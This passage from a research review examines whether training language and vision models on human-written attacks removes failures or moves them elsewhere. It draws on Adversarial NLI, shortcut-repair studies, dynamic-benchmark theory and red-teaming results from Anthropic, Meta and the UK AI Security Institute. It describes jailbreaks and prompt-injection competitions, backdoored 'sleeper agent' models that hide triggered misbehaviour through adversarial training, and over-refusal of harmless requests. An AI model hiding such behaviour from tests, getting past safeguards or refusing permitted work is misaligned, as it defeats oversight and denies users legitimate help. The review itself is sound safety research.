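It also makes one of the gains in *Adversarial NLI* less convincing. RoBERTa's accuracy on the same numerical test rose from 62.1% to 80.6% after training on the human-written rounds, but a model can score near 80% there without doing arithmetic. RoBERTa had not trained on the test's own examples, though, so it had less chance to learn the rules that make this possible.

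The losses on the original test also depend on the training method. BiDAF lost 7% on SQuAD when Liu and colleagues continued training it on hard examples alone. It lost less than one point when Jia and Liang trained it on hard examples mixed with all of SQuAD.

### Did the breaks change type in *Adversarial NLI*?

If failures move when people keep attacking a retrained model, the kinds of failure they find should change from round to round. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, looked for this in the 3,200 development examples of *Adversarial NLI*, all confirmed model failures. A linguist spent several hundred hours marking which kinds of reasoning each example needed. A second annotator marked 200 of the examples and agreed with the linguist on 92% of decisions about broad types of reasoning and 75% of decisions about narrower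 types.

The table gives the share of each round's breaks that involve each broad type. An example can have several types. The last three columns multiply these shares by the overall fooling rates (18.3%, 8.1% and 8.6%) to estimate how many breaks of each type the writers found per 100 examples.

| Type of reasoning | Round 1 share | Round 2 share | Round 3 share | Round 1 per 100 | Round 2 per 100 | Round 3 per 100 |
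|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Basic logic and word meaning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| What a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Tricky wording and implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 10.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

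Judging by the shares alone, writers seem to have moved from numbers to logic and word meaning. Nie and colleagues saw a similar shift in their smaller sample, where inferences that depend on word meaning rose from 13% to 31% of the breaks. They thought the retrained models had pushed writers toward harder and more creative examples.

Between rounds 1 and 2, the estimated number of breaks per 100 examples fell for every type. Logic and word meaning made up a larger share of the breaks in round 2 only because the other types fell faster. If failures had only moved, some type should have become more common per attempt. These estimates are rough because nobody recorded how often writers tried each type. RoBERTa had also replaced BERT by round 2.

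Breaks involving logic and word meaning did become more common per attempt in round 3, but the passages had also changed. Rounds 1 and 2 used only Wikipedia, while round 3 added news, fiction and other text. Across all rounds, numbers appear in 39.7% of Wikipedia breaks, 17.2% of news breaks and 3.5% of fiction breaks. The average for rounds 1 and 2 is also about 39.7%, so numbers must have been about as common in the Wikipedia breaks of round 3. The drop in number breaks in the table therefore comes mostly from the new sources. There is little sign that writers abandoned numbers on Wikipedia passages, even after two rounds of retraining.

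Williams and colleagues also report the average probability that each model gave to the correct label. The round 1 examples offer the fairest comparison of the two RoBERTa versions, because their writers were trying to fool BERT. The version trained through round 1 averaged between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on the type of reasoning. Training on round 2 as well raised the average for all five broad types, to between 0.65 and 0.73. But the round 1 set contains only inputs that BERT got wrong, and a new failure would be on an input that the old model got right.

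The round 3 examples come closer to a test for new failures, because people wrote them against the RoBERTa version trained through round 2. On the examples that fooled it, the version trained only through round 1 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.24 to 0.29, depending on the type of reasoning. A copy of the newer version gave it 0.20 to 0.25. The older version did hardly any better, so most of these failures probably existed before the retraining. The gap was widest on numerical reasoning (0.29 against 0.20), where retraining may have caused some new failures. But part of any gap arises because the researchers kept only examples that had fooled the newer version.

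About 60% of the breaks in every round involved outside facts or plausibility, though the hardest type for the models overall was working out what names and pronouns refer to. Among the examples involving outside facts or plausibility, the round 3 model did worst on debatable statements, which were three times as common in round 3 as in round 1. Some of the remaining failures may therefore be on questions where people also disagree.

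### When repairing one shortcut strengthens another

The two main studies in which a repair creates new failures use images, not attacks written by people. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of car pictures to test whether a model can tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has two misleading cues, the background (an alley or a forest road) and an object beside the car (a fire hydrant or a cow). In the training data, each cue matches the type of car 95% of the time.

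The researchers then repaired one cue at a time with gDRO, which uses labels for a known cue to improve the model on its worst group of examples. They also tried Just Train Twice (JTT), which is closer to retraining on breaks than gDRO is. JTT trains a model briefly, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. The accuracies below are calculated from the published gaps, and the last column is the unweighted average of the three columns before it.

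| Training method | Usual mix of pictures | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Average when misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 | 65.7 |
| gDRO, background only | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 | 66.8 |
| gDRO, object only | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 | 66.8 |
| gDRO, both cues | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 81.3 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9 | 87.8 | 82.6 | 55.8 | 75.4 |
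| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6 | 71.3 | 89.3 | 42.5 | 67.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 93.1 |

Repairing the model's reliance on the background raised accuracy by 9.5 points on pictures with a misleading background but lowered it by 17.3 points on pictures with a misleading object, so at least 17% of the latter went from right to wrong. Repairing its reliance on the object had the opposite effect. Average accuracy over the misleading pictures barely changed, so in this case the failures did move. The ordinary model already relied on the object to some extent, so the background repair worsened an existing weakness.

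With JTT, which shortcut got worse depended on when the researchers collected the errors. The ordinary model relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data and had shifted toward the object after two. Its errors after one pass therefore trained the second model to rely less on the background, and its errors after two trained it to rely less on the object. Human attackers face a similar limit, since they can only write examples that exploit the shortcuts the current model uses.

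Failures don't always move elsewhere. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of cue and another layer that sets how much weight each one gets. It nearly removed both weaknesses, but only because the researchers specified the cues in advance.

The effect was much smaller on ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, carry a Chinese watermark, and models learn to label watermarked pictures as cartons. Adding the watermark to test pictures raised a standard model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After the researchers trained the model to rely less on texture, the rise was 36 points, which they count as stronger reliance on the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the 6-point difference is three pictures. Across all classes, adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.9 points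 after this training, compared with 25.4 for the standard model.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that the field lacks a theory of when repairing one shortcut strengthens another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests check only whether a model avoids the known shortcuts, so they can miss a model that has switched to an unknown one.

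### When no model can resist both attacks

Failures would have to move if resisting one attack made a model vulnerable to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that this can happen. In the paper's invented task, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has many weak features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. One attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, and the other may change the features by a total of up to 2.

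An argument in three steps shows why no classifier can resist both:

1. Take an input with the label $+1$. The first attacker lowers every weak feature by $2\eta$, so their means become $-\eta$. The strong feature is still $+1$ with probability $p_0$.
2. Take an input with the label $-1$. The second attacker flips the sign of the strong feature, which is a change of 2, so it is now $+1$ with probability $p_0$. The weak features still have means of $-\eta$.
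3. The two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution, but their labels differ. Whatever a classifier answers, it is wrong in one of the two cases.

The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the two error rates add up to at least 1:

$$\frac{R_{\text{first}} + R_{\text{second}}}{2} \ge \frac{1}{2} .$$

Always giving the same answer would do as well.

The conflict was less extreme on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Tramèr and Boneh trained one model against small changes to every pixel and another against large changes to a few pixels. Against the attacks they were trained on, the models scored 71.0% and 66.2%. A single model trained on both scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose the worse attack for each picture. Without any conflict it could have reached 66.2%, so the conflict lowered the score by about five points. The ordinary model had scored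 0.0% against both attacks, so the conflict limits how much one model can gain, but training didn't turn any earlier success against these attacks into a failure.

A model trained against two kinds of attack can still fail when an attacker combines them. Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model against pixel changes and against small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind and 56.0% when the attacker could mix the two.

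Training can also hide failures instead of removing them. On handwritten digits, a model trained against three kinds of pixel change appeared to resist attacks that follow its gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect its errors. Attacks that don't need the gradient cut its accuracy to 52%. The training had made the gradient useless for finding failures but left many of them in place. An attacker who relies on information such as the gradient or a displayed score can therefore take longer to find a failure even though the number of failures hasn't fallen much.

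The theorem is a poor guide to language tasks. It assumes two altered inputs that look the same but have different right answers, so no reader could get both right. Checkers are supposed to remove such examples from human-written data. People scored 93.2% on the expert-written test in the 20-round study, so any conflicts between the test's different kinds of reasoning don't prevent a score far above what any model there achieved.

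### Harmless inputs that look like attacks

A language model over-refuses when it declines a request it could have answered safely. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for this behaviour, gives the example of a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them.

*XSTest* (2023) is a set of safe requests that look superficially like unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of them. Llama 2.0, an open model from Meta, didn't explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful", while a later version answered readily. *XSTest* attributes the refusals to over-sensitivity to certain words. It also found that instructions in the system prompt could change this behaviour, but not reliably.

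These results don't show that training on attacks caused the refusals, because the models differ in many other ways. Studies that test a model before and after retraining give better evidence, but their results differ. Dinan and colleagues' classifier flagged more harmless comments after adversarial training, while Redwood's blocked slightly fewer harmless story snippets. False alarms from Sangfor's guardrail rose sharply only when the training data left out the easy examples.

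Retraining can make a model refuse many more harmless requests that resemble attacks while barely changing its refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Suppose that one request in 200 is such a lookalike, and that retraining raises the refusal rate on lookalikes from 10% to 60%. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.25 percentage points. Developers therefore have to test lookalikes separately, on the same model before and after retraining. The test should use new lookalikes, since a model can learn the ones in its training data as easily as it learns the attacks.

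### Good behaviour that depends on signs of an attack

A model that has learned to react to how an attack looks will reject harmless inputs that resemble attacks and accept harmful ones that don't. A test for both mistakes needs harmful and harmless inputs that resemble attacks, and harmful and harmless inputs that don't.

| | Looks like a known attack | Looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Rejected | Accepted (good behaviour depended on the signs) |
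| Harmless | Rejected (over-correction) | Accepted |

The rate at which the usual attackers fool the model covers only the top-left cell, where the model does well. Jia and Liang's changed attack partly tests the top-right cell, because it removed the marks the model had learned to recognise. dmz suspects something similar of the injury classifier.

The strongest warning comes from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the input. The misbehaviour survived adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, this training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour and looked safe in tests. Because the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training on human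 attacks would produce anything like it.

### What holds for human-written attacks

For attacks that people write, the evidence best supports the view that the failures attackers find later existed before the repair. The injury classifier's cross-version table and the older RoBERTa version's low scores on the round 3 breaks in *Adversarial NLI* are direct evidence for this.

It is much less certain whether repairs cause new failures. The injury classifier's attackers started from snippets that already described injuries, so its cross-version table would tend not to show new failures on other kinds of text. The *Adversarial NLI* scores are averages over broad types of reasoning, which could hide a small group of new failures. A dynamic data collection with many rounds would be a good place to look for them input by input, because each round produces a version of the model and a set of human-written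 examples that fooled it.

Models can over-correct after training on human-written attacks, as in Dinan and colleagues' study, but Redwood's classifier shows that this can be avoided. The evidence on language models lacks a comparison of the same model trained with and without human attacks, scored on harmless requests that resemble those attacks.

The evidence that good behaviour depends on signs of an attack comes from experiments with planted triggers and program-generated sentences. No study has tested this dependence with human-written attacks by keeping the harmful content fixed and changing only how much the input looks like an attack.

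## Should repeated rounds be expected to end in a model that cannot be fooled?

Repeated rounds probably won't produce a model that cannot be fooled. In theory, they can make errors much rarer, and even eliminate them under ideal conditions, but human writers don't meet those conditions. Kiela and colleagues value repeated rounds as a test because the examples keep changing, while a fixed benchmark eventually saturates. A developer who trains on the same rounds, by contrast, hopes that writers will run out of ways to fool the model.

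One theoretical result shows that progress can stall after three rounds. But another shows that a learner can reach a very low error rate with few breaks if attackers keep supplying the right kind of break.

### How progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, model dynamic collection as a cycle:

1. Researchers train a model on the current mixture of data.
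2. Writers return a fair sample of its errors, meaning that each error turns up as often as it would among ordinary inputs.
3. The next mixture gives equal weight to the original data and to the errors from each round so far.

The final classifier is a majority vote of all the models. There are two possible labels, and at least one model of the kind being trained answers every input correctly.

If training is perfect, each model makes no errors on its own mixture, which includes the errors of all earlier models. No two models then share an error, so a majority vote of three models is always right.

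If each model errs on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its mixture, two models can share some errors, but not many. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. If the original data match the ordinary mix of inputs, the proof bounds the vote's error at $11\varepsilon^2$, or 0.11% for $\varepsilon$ = 1%.

Further rounds may add little. For any number of rounds, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the models' vote is still wrong on at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ of inputs. With $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the construction has 800 equally common inputs. Each model gets 20 of them wrong, and one of the 20 is the same for every model. Writers report this shared input in every round, but it makes up only a twentieth of each round's breaks. A model that still gets it wrong errs on no more than 5% of its training mixture, which is within the 10% tolerance,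 so training never has to fix it. After 20 models, the construction can reuse those models forever. The vote always fails on the shared input, an error rate of 0.125%, and someone who knows which input it is can fool the vote every time.

This is a worst case. At $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the guarantee after three rounds is an error of at most 0.11% and the floor is 0.00125%, so later rounds could still cut the error up to 88-fold without contradicting the theorem.

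To test whether such stalls happen in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle on CIFAR-10 and on 50,000 SNLI examples. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. They then trained a series of models, giving more weight to the examples that earlier models had missed. The average error of the models' combined vote never reached zero on either dataset. Runs that resembled the worst case in their first few rounds tended to end with more errors (a correlation of 0.46 on images and 0.68 on NLI). The networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and no people wrote new examples, so the simulation is weak evidence about large models and human writers.

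### What disputed labels add

The stall above happens even though every input has a clear right answer. Shirali and colleagues also consider a case where a fraction $\delta$ of inputs have random labels. Any model gets about half of these inputs wrong, so every round still has examples that fool it.

Suppose $\delta$ = 5% of inputs have random labels, and the first model errs on at most $\varepsilon$ = 1% of inputs for any other reason. The model errs on half of the randomly labeled inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs, so they make up at least 2.5 / 3.5 ≈ 71% of its breaks. The next training mixture is half original data and half breaks, so their share of the mixture rises from 5% to at least 38%. The problem gets worse as models improve, because other errors become rarer while the random labels keep producing breaks. By the theorem, randomly labeled inputs remain a substantial share of the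 training mixture for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\varepsilon$.

Checkers can prevent much of this by discarding examples they disagree on. Adversarial data need this filtering more than ordinary data because labellers disagree about adversarial examples more often, as they did in the injury project.

### What a more complex design gains

Shirali and colleagues also propose a design with nine training rounds in three groups of three. The three models in a group vote, writers try to fool that combined vote, and the examples it gets wrong go into the data for the next group. The final classifier takes a vote among the three groups.

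The error is then at most about $543\varepsilon^3$. At $\varepsilon$ = 1% this upper bound is 0.054%, half that of the simple design, but reaching it takes three times as many rounds. Above $\varepsilon$ ≈ 2% the upper bound is worse than the simple design's. The error also has a lower bound of $\varepsilon^3/2$, which rules out the hoped-for error of order $\varepsilon^4$. The groups have to work one after another, because teams working at the same time might report the same failures.

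### When a few breaks are enough

Głuch and Urbanke (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness*. Their bound uses the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way.

A learner that sees only ordinary examples may need on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ of them to reach error $\varepsilon$. A learner that can show its current model to an attacker, and get back a fair sample of that model's errors, needs at most on the order of

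$$\left(d + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta'}\right)\log^9\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

breaks, where $\delta'$ is the chance that the procedure fails. The count is of single breaks, and the learner shows the attacker far fewer versions of the model than that.

The reason is that a model that fails once in 100,000 inputs needs about 100,000 ordinary examples to reveal one failure, whereas every break reveals one. The ideal procedure would work like this:

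1. Start with a model whose error is $\eta$, and collect a number of breaks proportional to $d$.
2. Train a second model on these breaks, so that it is right on at least half of the inputs that the first model gets wrong.
3. Use the second model on those inputs and the first model everywhere else. The error is now at most $\eta/2$.
4. Repeat. Going from 10% to 0.1% takes seven halvings.

The learner can't carry out step 3 directly, because it doesn't know where the first model is wrong. Głuch and Urbanke instead use a vote of many models, with two safeguards. First, because breaks include only inputs the vote gets wrong, new models could unlearn what it gets right. To prevent this, the learner also shows the attacker versions of the vote with the answers reversed on chosen groups of inputs, which lets it collect examples from regions the vote had right. Second, the learner caps the vote totals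 so that the vote can't become wrong on any input by an ever larger margin.

The published bound is far from practical. Its exponent is nine, so ignoring constants, it is lower than $d/\varepsilon$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $4 \times 10^{-16}$. The halving argument is more informative than the bound about what breaks can do.

An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Robustness* (2021), presents the result as a dilemma for the attacker. Either the attacker keeps returning fair samples of the model's errors and the model reaches error $\varepsilon$, or at some point the examples stop being a fair sample. In the second case, the attacker may still be finding errors.

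### Which assumption separates the results

Both results assume that a perfect model exists and that attackers return a fair sample of errors, but they differ in what the attackers attack. In the simple design of Shirali and colleagues, writers attack each new model separately, although the final classifier is the vote, so the shared error in the 800-input example stays at a twentieth of the breaks. If writers attacked the vote, the input behind that error would make up all of the breaks, and the next model would have to learn it. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker does attack the vote, as do the writers between groups in the nine-round design.

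Imperfect training alone doesn't cause the stall. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues analyse a form of boosting, in which each new model concentrates on the inputs that the combined classifier handles worst. With the same tolerance $\varepsilon$ in every round, the error after $t$ rounds is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,t}{2}\right).$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 10%, this bound drops below the 0.125% floor after 21 rounds and keeps falling. They consider the method impractical because it requires reweighting every possible input.

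Real projects usually deploy the latest model instead of a vote, and the theoretical guarantee for that model is weaker. With equal weights, the original data make up only a tenth of the tenth model's mixture, so at $\varepsilon$ = 1% that model could get 10% of the original data wrong and still meet its tolerance. Developers can avoid this by keeping the share of standard data fixed.

### Where human writers depart from the theory

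The theorems cover the number of breaks but not the time people need to find them. As errors become rarer, people take longer to find each one and eventually stop looking.

People looking for a model's errors submit the kinds of errors they know how to find. In the injury project, the contractors relied on a handful of strategies. By Głuch and Urbanke's definition, an attacker who fools the model the same way every day has failed, even though the attacks still work.

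*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the attacker's choice of adversarial examples can matter. Suppose exactly one of $n$ inputs is positive, and each model the learner proposes must mark one input as positive. A hostile attacker can respond to each wrong guess by showing only that the guessed input is negative, which forces $n-1$ rounds, or 999 for 1,000 inputs. If the attacker instead picks at random between the two inputs on which the guess and the truth differ, each reply has a one-in-two chance of revealing the answer, and the learner needs about two rounds.

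More generally, Braverman and colleagues prove that few rounds suffice when the choice of break is symmetric, meaning that it would be the same if the model and the truth swapped places. The number of rounds then depends on the Littlestone dimension, the length of the longest series of questions, each chosen after the last answer, for which every pattern of answers fits some model in the class. In this example, the dimension is 1 for every $n$. The choice is not symmetric when writers only try to pass offensive messages off as safe, as in the study by Dinan and colleagues, because they never report harmless messages that the classifier flags.

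When people disagree about the right answer, no model fits every label, so the halving argument and the three-model vote are no longer justified.

These departures affect the two main results differently. Głuch and Urbanke's guarantee requires a fair sample, and they acknowledge that real attacks may be distributed differently from a model's errors. Shirali and colleagues argue that assuming ideal writers makes their negative result stronger, since real ones would do worse. That holds for lazier writers, but a persistent writer could do better than the ideal. Someone who noticed that the same input kept fooling the model, and submitted it often enough to fill more than a tenth of the mixture, would force the next model to learn it.

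### An illustration with many rare failures

The region notation shows what limited effort does to the curve. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that an attempt by a writer exposes the failure in region $k$ with probability $q_k$, and that retraining then repairs the region completely and for good. After $n$ attempts, the region is still unrepaired with probability $(1-q_k)^n$, so the expected remaining failure is

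$$E_n = \sum_k p_k e_k (1-q_k)^n .$$

The expected fooling rate on the next attempt is $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)^n$.

| | Number of regions | Share of inputs, each ($p_k$) | Error rate ($e_k$) | Chance per attempt, each ($q_k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common regions | 5 | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Rare regions | 1,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 0.005% |

The model handles all other inputs correctly. At the start, common regions account for 5 points of total failure and rare ones for 2.5. In the last column of the next table, repairs are no longer assumed to hold, and every repaired region has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing again after each attempt.

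| Attempts | Fooling rate | Remaining failure | Remaining failure if repairs can lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

In the first 100 attempts, writers find nearly all of the common regions but only about five of the rare ones, and the fooling rate falls by almost 20 points. The next 900 attempts lower it by only half a point, because writers are by then searching among rare regions. Halving what remains takes almost 14,000 more attempts. The fall in the fooling rate also overstates the model's improvement. After 100 attempts, the fooling rate is about a fifth of its starting value, while total failure is still about a third of its starting value.

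If retraining sometimes undoes old repairs, the curve looks the same for the first 1,000 attempts and then flattens. Writers find a given rare region about once in 20,000 attempts, but its repair lasts only about 10,000 attempts on average, so in the long run two-thirds of the rare regions are failing at any time. Common regions are rarely failing, because writers find one again within about 25 attempts after its repair is undone.

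The formula also treats each $q_k$ as fixed, but it depends on who is attacking. After 1,000 attempts, each rare region has a 95% chance of being unrepaired. Suppose a new team knows a trick that reaches 100 of these regions, each with a 0.2% chance per attempt. About 19% of their attempts would succeed through that trick alone, while the old team now fools the same model less than 5% of the time. A region that no writer thinks to try has $q_k = 0$, so no number of rounds will repair it.

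## Do people still break language models that were trained on human attacks?

People still break these models. By late 2025, UK government experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested, and entrants in two large public competitions had broken every kind of model on offer. Some models now take experts hours to break, while earlier ones took minutes. This improvement is hard to attribute to training on human attacks, because developers have moved towards training on attacks written by other models, and each new model differs from the last in many other ways.

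### How researchers measure the effort

In red teaming, developers pay people to attack a language model and record which attacks succeed. A break is usually an answer that the developer's rules forbid, such as detailed help with a weapon, or an action that an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) should not have taken. Researchers report the results as the fooling rate (usually called the attack success rate in red teaming), breaks per person-hour, or the time until the first break.

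A new model can be harder to break per attempt but take less time to break. Suppose attackers try 10 inputs an hour against one model and 2% succeed, so they find a break every five hours on average. Against the next model only 1% succeed, but new software lets the attackers try 30 inputs an hour, so they find a break every 3 hours 20 minutes.

An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which entrants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. Of those submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

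The time to the first break is easy to understand but very noisy. Suppose that breaks arrive at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that an attacker has found none after $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average wait is $1/\lambda$. If an expert breaks two equally hard models once each, the chance that the second takes at least $r$ times as long as the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+r} .$$

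A threefold rise would therefore appear one time in four by luck.

Comparisons over time have other problems. Besides gaining practice, attackers reuse attacks that worked on earlier models. A larger bounty attracts more skilled people and keeps them working longer. A new model usually also differs in its general training and filters, so if it takes longer to break, that is weak evidence about the effect of its attack training.

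The injury study, in which the time attackers needed per break doubled, avoided these problems by randomly assigning attackers to versions of one classifier. None of the tests with human attackers described below isolates the effect of attack training this way.

### Crowdworkers against four types of model

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic. The workers talked with a model and tried to make it respond harmfully. The researchers assigned them to models at random and did not tell them which one they faced. The study tested four types of model, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

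| Type of model | How it works | Learned from human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reads one example conversation before it answers | No |
| Prompted | Reads 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 answers, from which a scoring model picks the 2 least harmful | Yes, through the scoring model |
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | Trains to write answers that the scoring model rates highly | Yes, through the scoring model |

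The scoring model learned from attacks that people wrote against the largest prompted model. At each turn, a worker saw two of that model's answers and marked the more harmful one. The scoring model also learned to recognise helpful answers, because a model can be harmless just by refusing to help.

By the workers' own ratings, the prompted models were no harder to break than the plain ones, and the rejection-sampling models were the hardest. But Ganguli and colleagues found that the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive. As with Dinan and colleagues' classifier, attack results alone aren't enough to distinguish evasiveness from good judgement.

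The best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other types of model showed no trend with size. This result comes from the scoring model's ratings of the answers, which RLHF trains a model to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The larger RLHF models may have been safer in ways that the workers' ratings were too coarse to detect, or they may only have been better at getting high ratings from the scoring model.

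The workers' ratings are also a rough measure. The workers counted about 35% of their attacks as successes. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among the four ratings of each attack was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. Two studies could therefore report different success rates for the same model just because they used different judges.

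About 50 workers wrote 80% of the attacks, and some reused the same template again and again because Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations. The main results held after the researchers adjusted for unusually prolific or skilled workers. But Anthropic's own staff found kinds of successful attack that appeared nowhere in the dataset's 38,961 attempts.

### Breaks per hour in Llama 2

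*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open language models, describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud. They attacked successive internal versions over several months. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the number of prompts that drew a violating response fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

Meta used the human-written attacks from its red-team exercises both for fine-tuning and for training on human feedback. The fourfold improvement can't be credited to them alone, because Meta also refined the model in other ways between the exercises and did not test a version with those refinements but without the attacks. It reports only the first and last rates, without the number of people or hours behind them.

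The model may have improved partly because it refused more requests. Meta's researchers acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes made the model refuse harmless requests.

Meta also tested each new version on the attacks that had succeeded in earlier exercises. On average, 90% of them no longer worked. In a cross-version table, this roughly corresponds to the new version's error rate on old attacks, about 10%. The error rate on similar unseen attacks would probably be higher, because the new version may have trained on some of the same prompts.

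The two figures suggest that attackers kept finding other failures. If the next group's breaks had been a fair sample of the same failures, repairing 90% of them would have cut the hourly rate about tenfold in one step, but the rate fell only fourfold over several steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because attackers with more practice could also explain the smaller drop.

### How long experts need

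The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is a government body that tests AI models by attacking them before and after release. As an early baseline, TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024) reports that all five models the institute had tested were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", and some gave harmful answers without any attack.

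The UK AI Security Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of harmful requests, for every system it tested. But in tests of requests for help with biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart.

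UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a 40-fold improvement. By the formula above, a gap that large would appear only about one time in 41 if the two systems were equally hard to break, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is much less certain, because with one break per system, a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. That interval assumes a steady rate of breaks, which is doubtful because the expert reused a publicly known weakness in the first test and had to develop a new attack in the second.

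The institute also does not name the two systems. They may come from different companies, whose models can vary widely even when released at about the same time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, the time needed to break the latest models ranges from about 30 minutes for some providers to about five hours for others, a tenfold difference.

The time needed to break a model also depends on the type of request. Developers have put the most effort into preventing biological misuse, and the institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were also quick to break, because users can remove trained refusals and switch off any separate filters. A single time for "current models" would hide these differences.

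The institute credits the progress to refusal training, separate systems that monitor conversations, and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers find. It does not estimate how much each contributed. The fixes probably rely partly on human attacks, but at least one of the monitoring systems the institute names, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, was trained on machine-written data.

General progress in AI doesn't seem to explain the gains. Across the models in a 2025 competition, the institute found almost no relation between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack ($R^2$ = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues found a weak relation that could easily be due to chance. The institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

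The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This does not show that progress stopped after the earlier seven-hour result, because the subject and probably the system were different. The team also uses automated tools, so an hour of an expert's time may now cover far more attempts than it did in earlier tests.

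### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the largest measurements of human attempts to break a single defence, the classifiers it uses to guard its language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first version, which was trained mainly on machine-written examples, including attacks that a model generated from descriptions of known methods.

They then invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and 183 took an active part. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, which may have overstated the hours, so the true total could be lower.

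Participants had to get answers to ten dangerous questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports had answers that counted for all ten questions, although nine had them for more than six. The most successful reports mostly relied on weaknesses in the automatic grading, so the researchers believe many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

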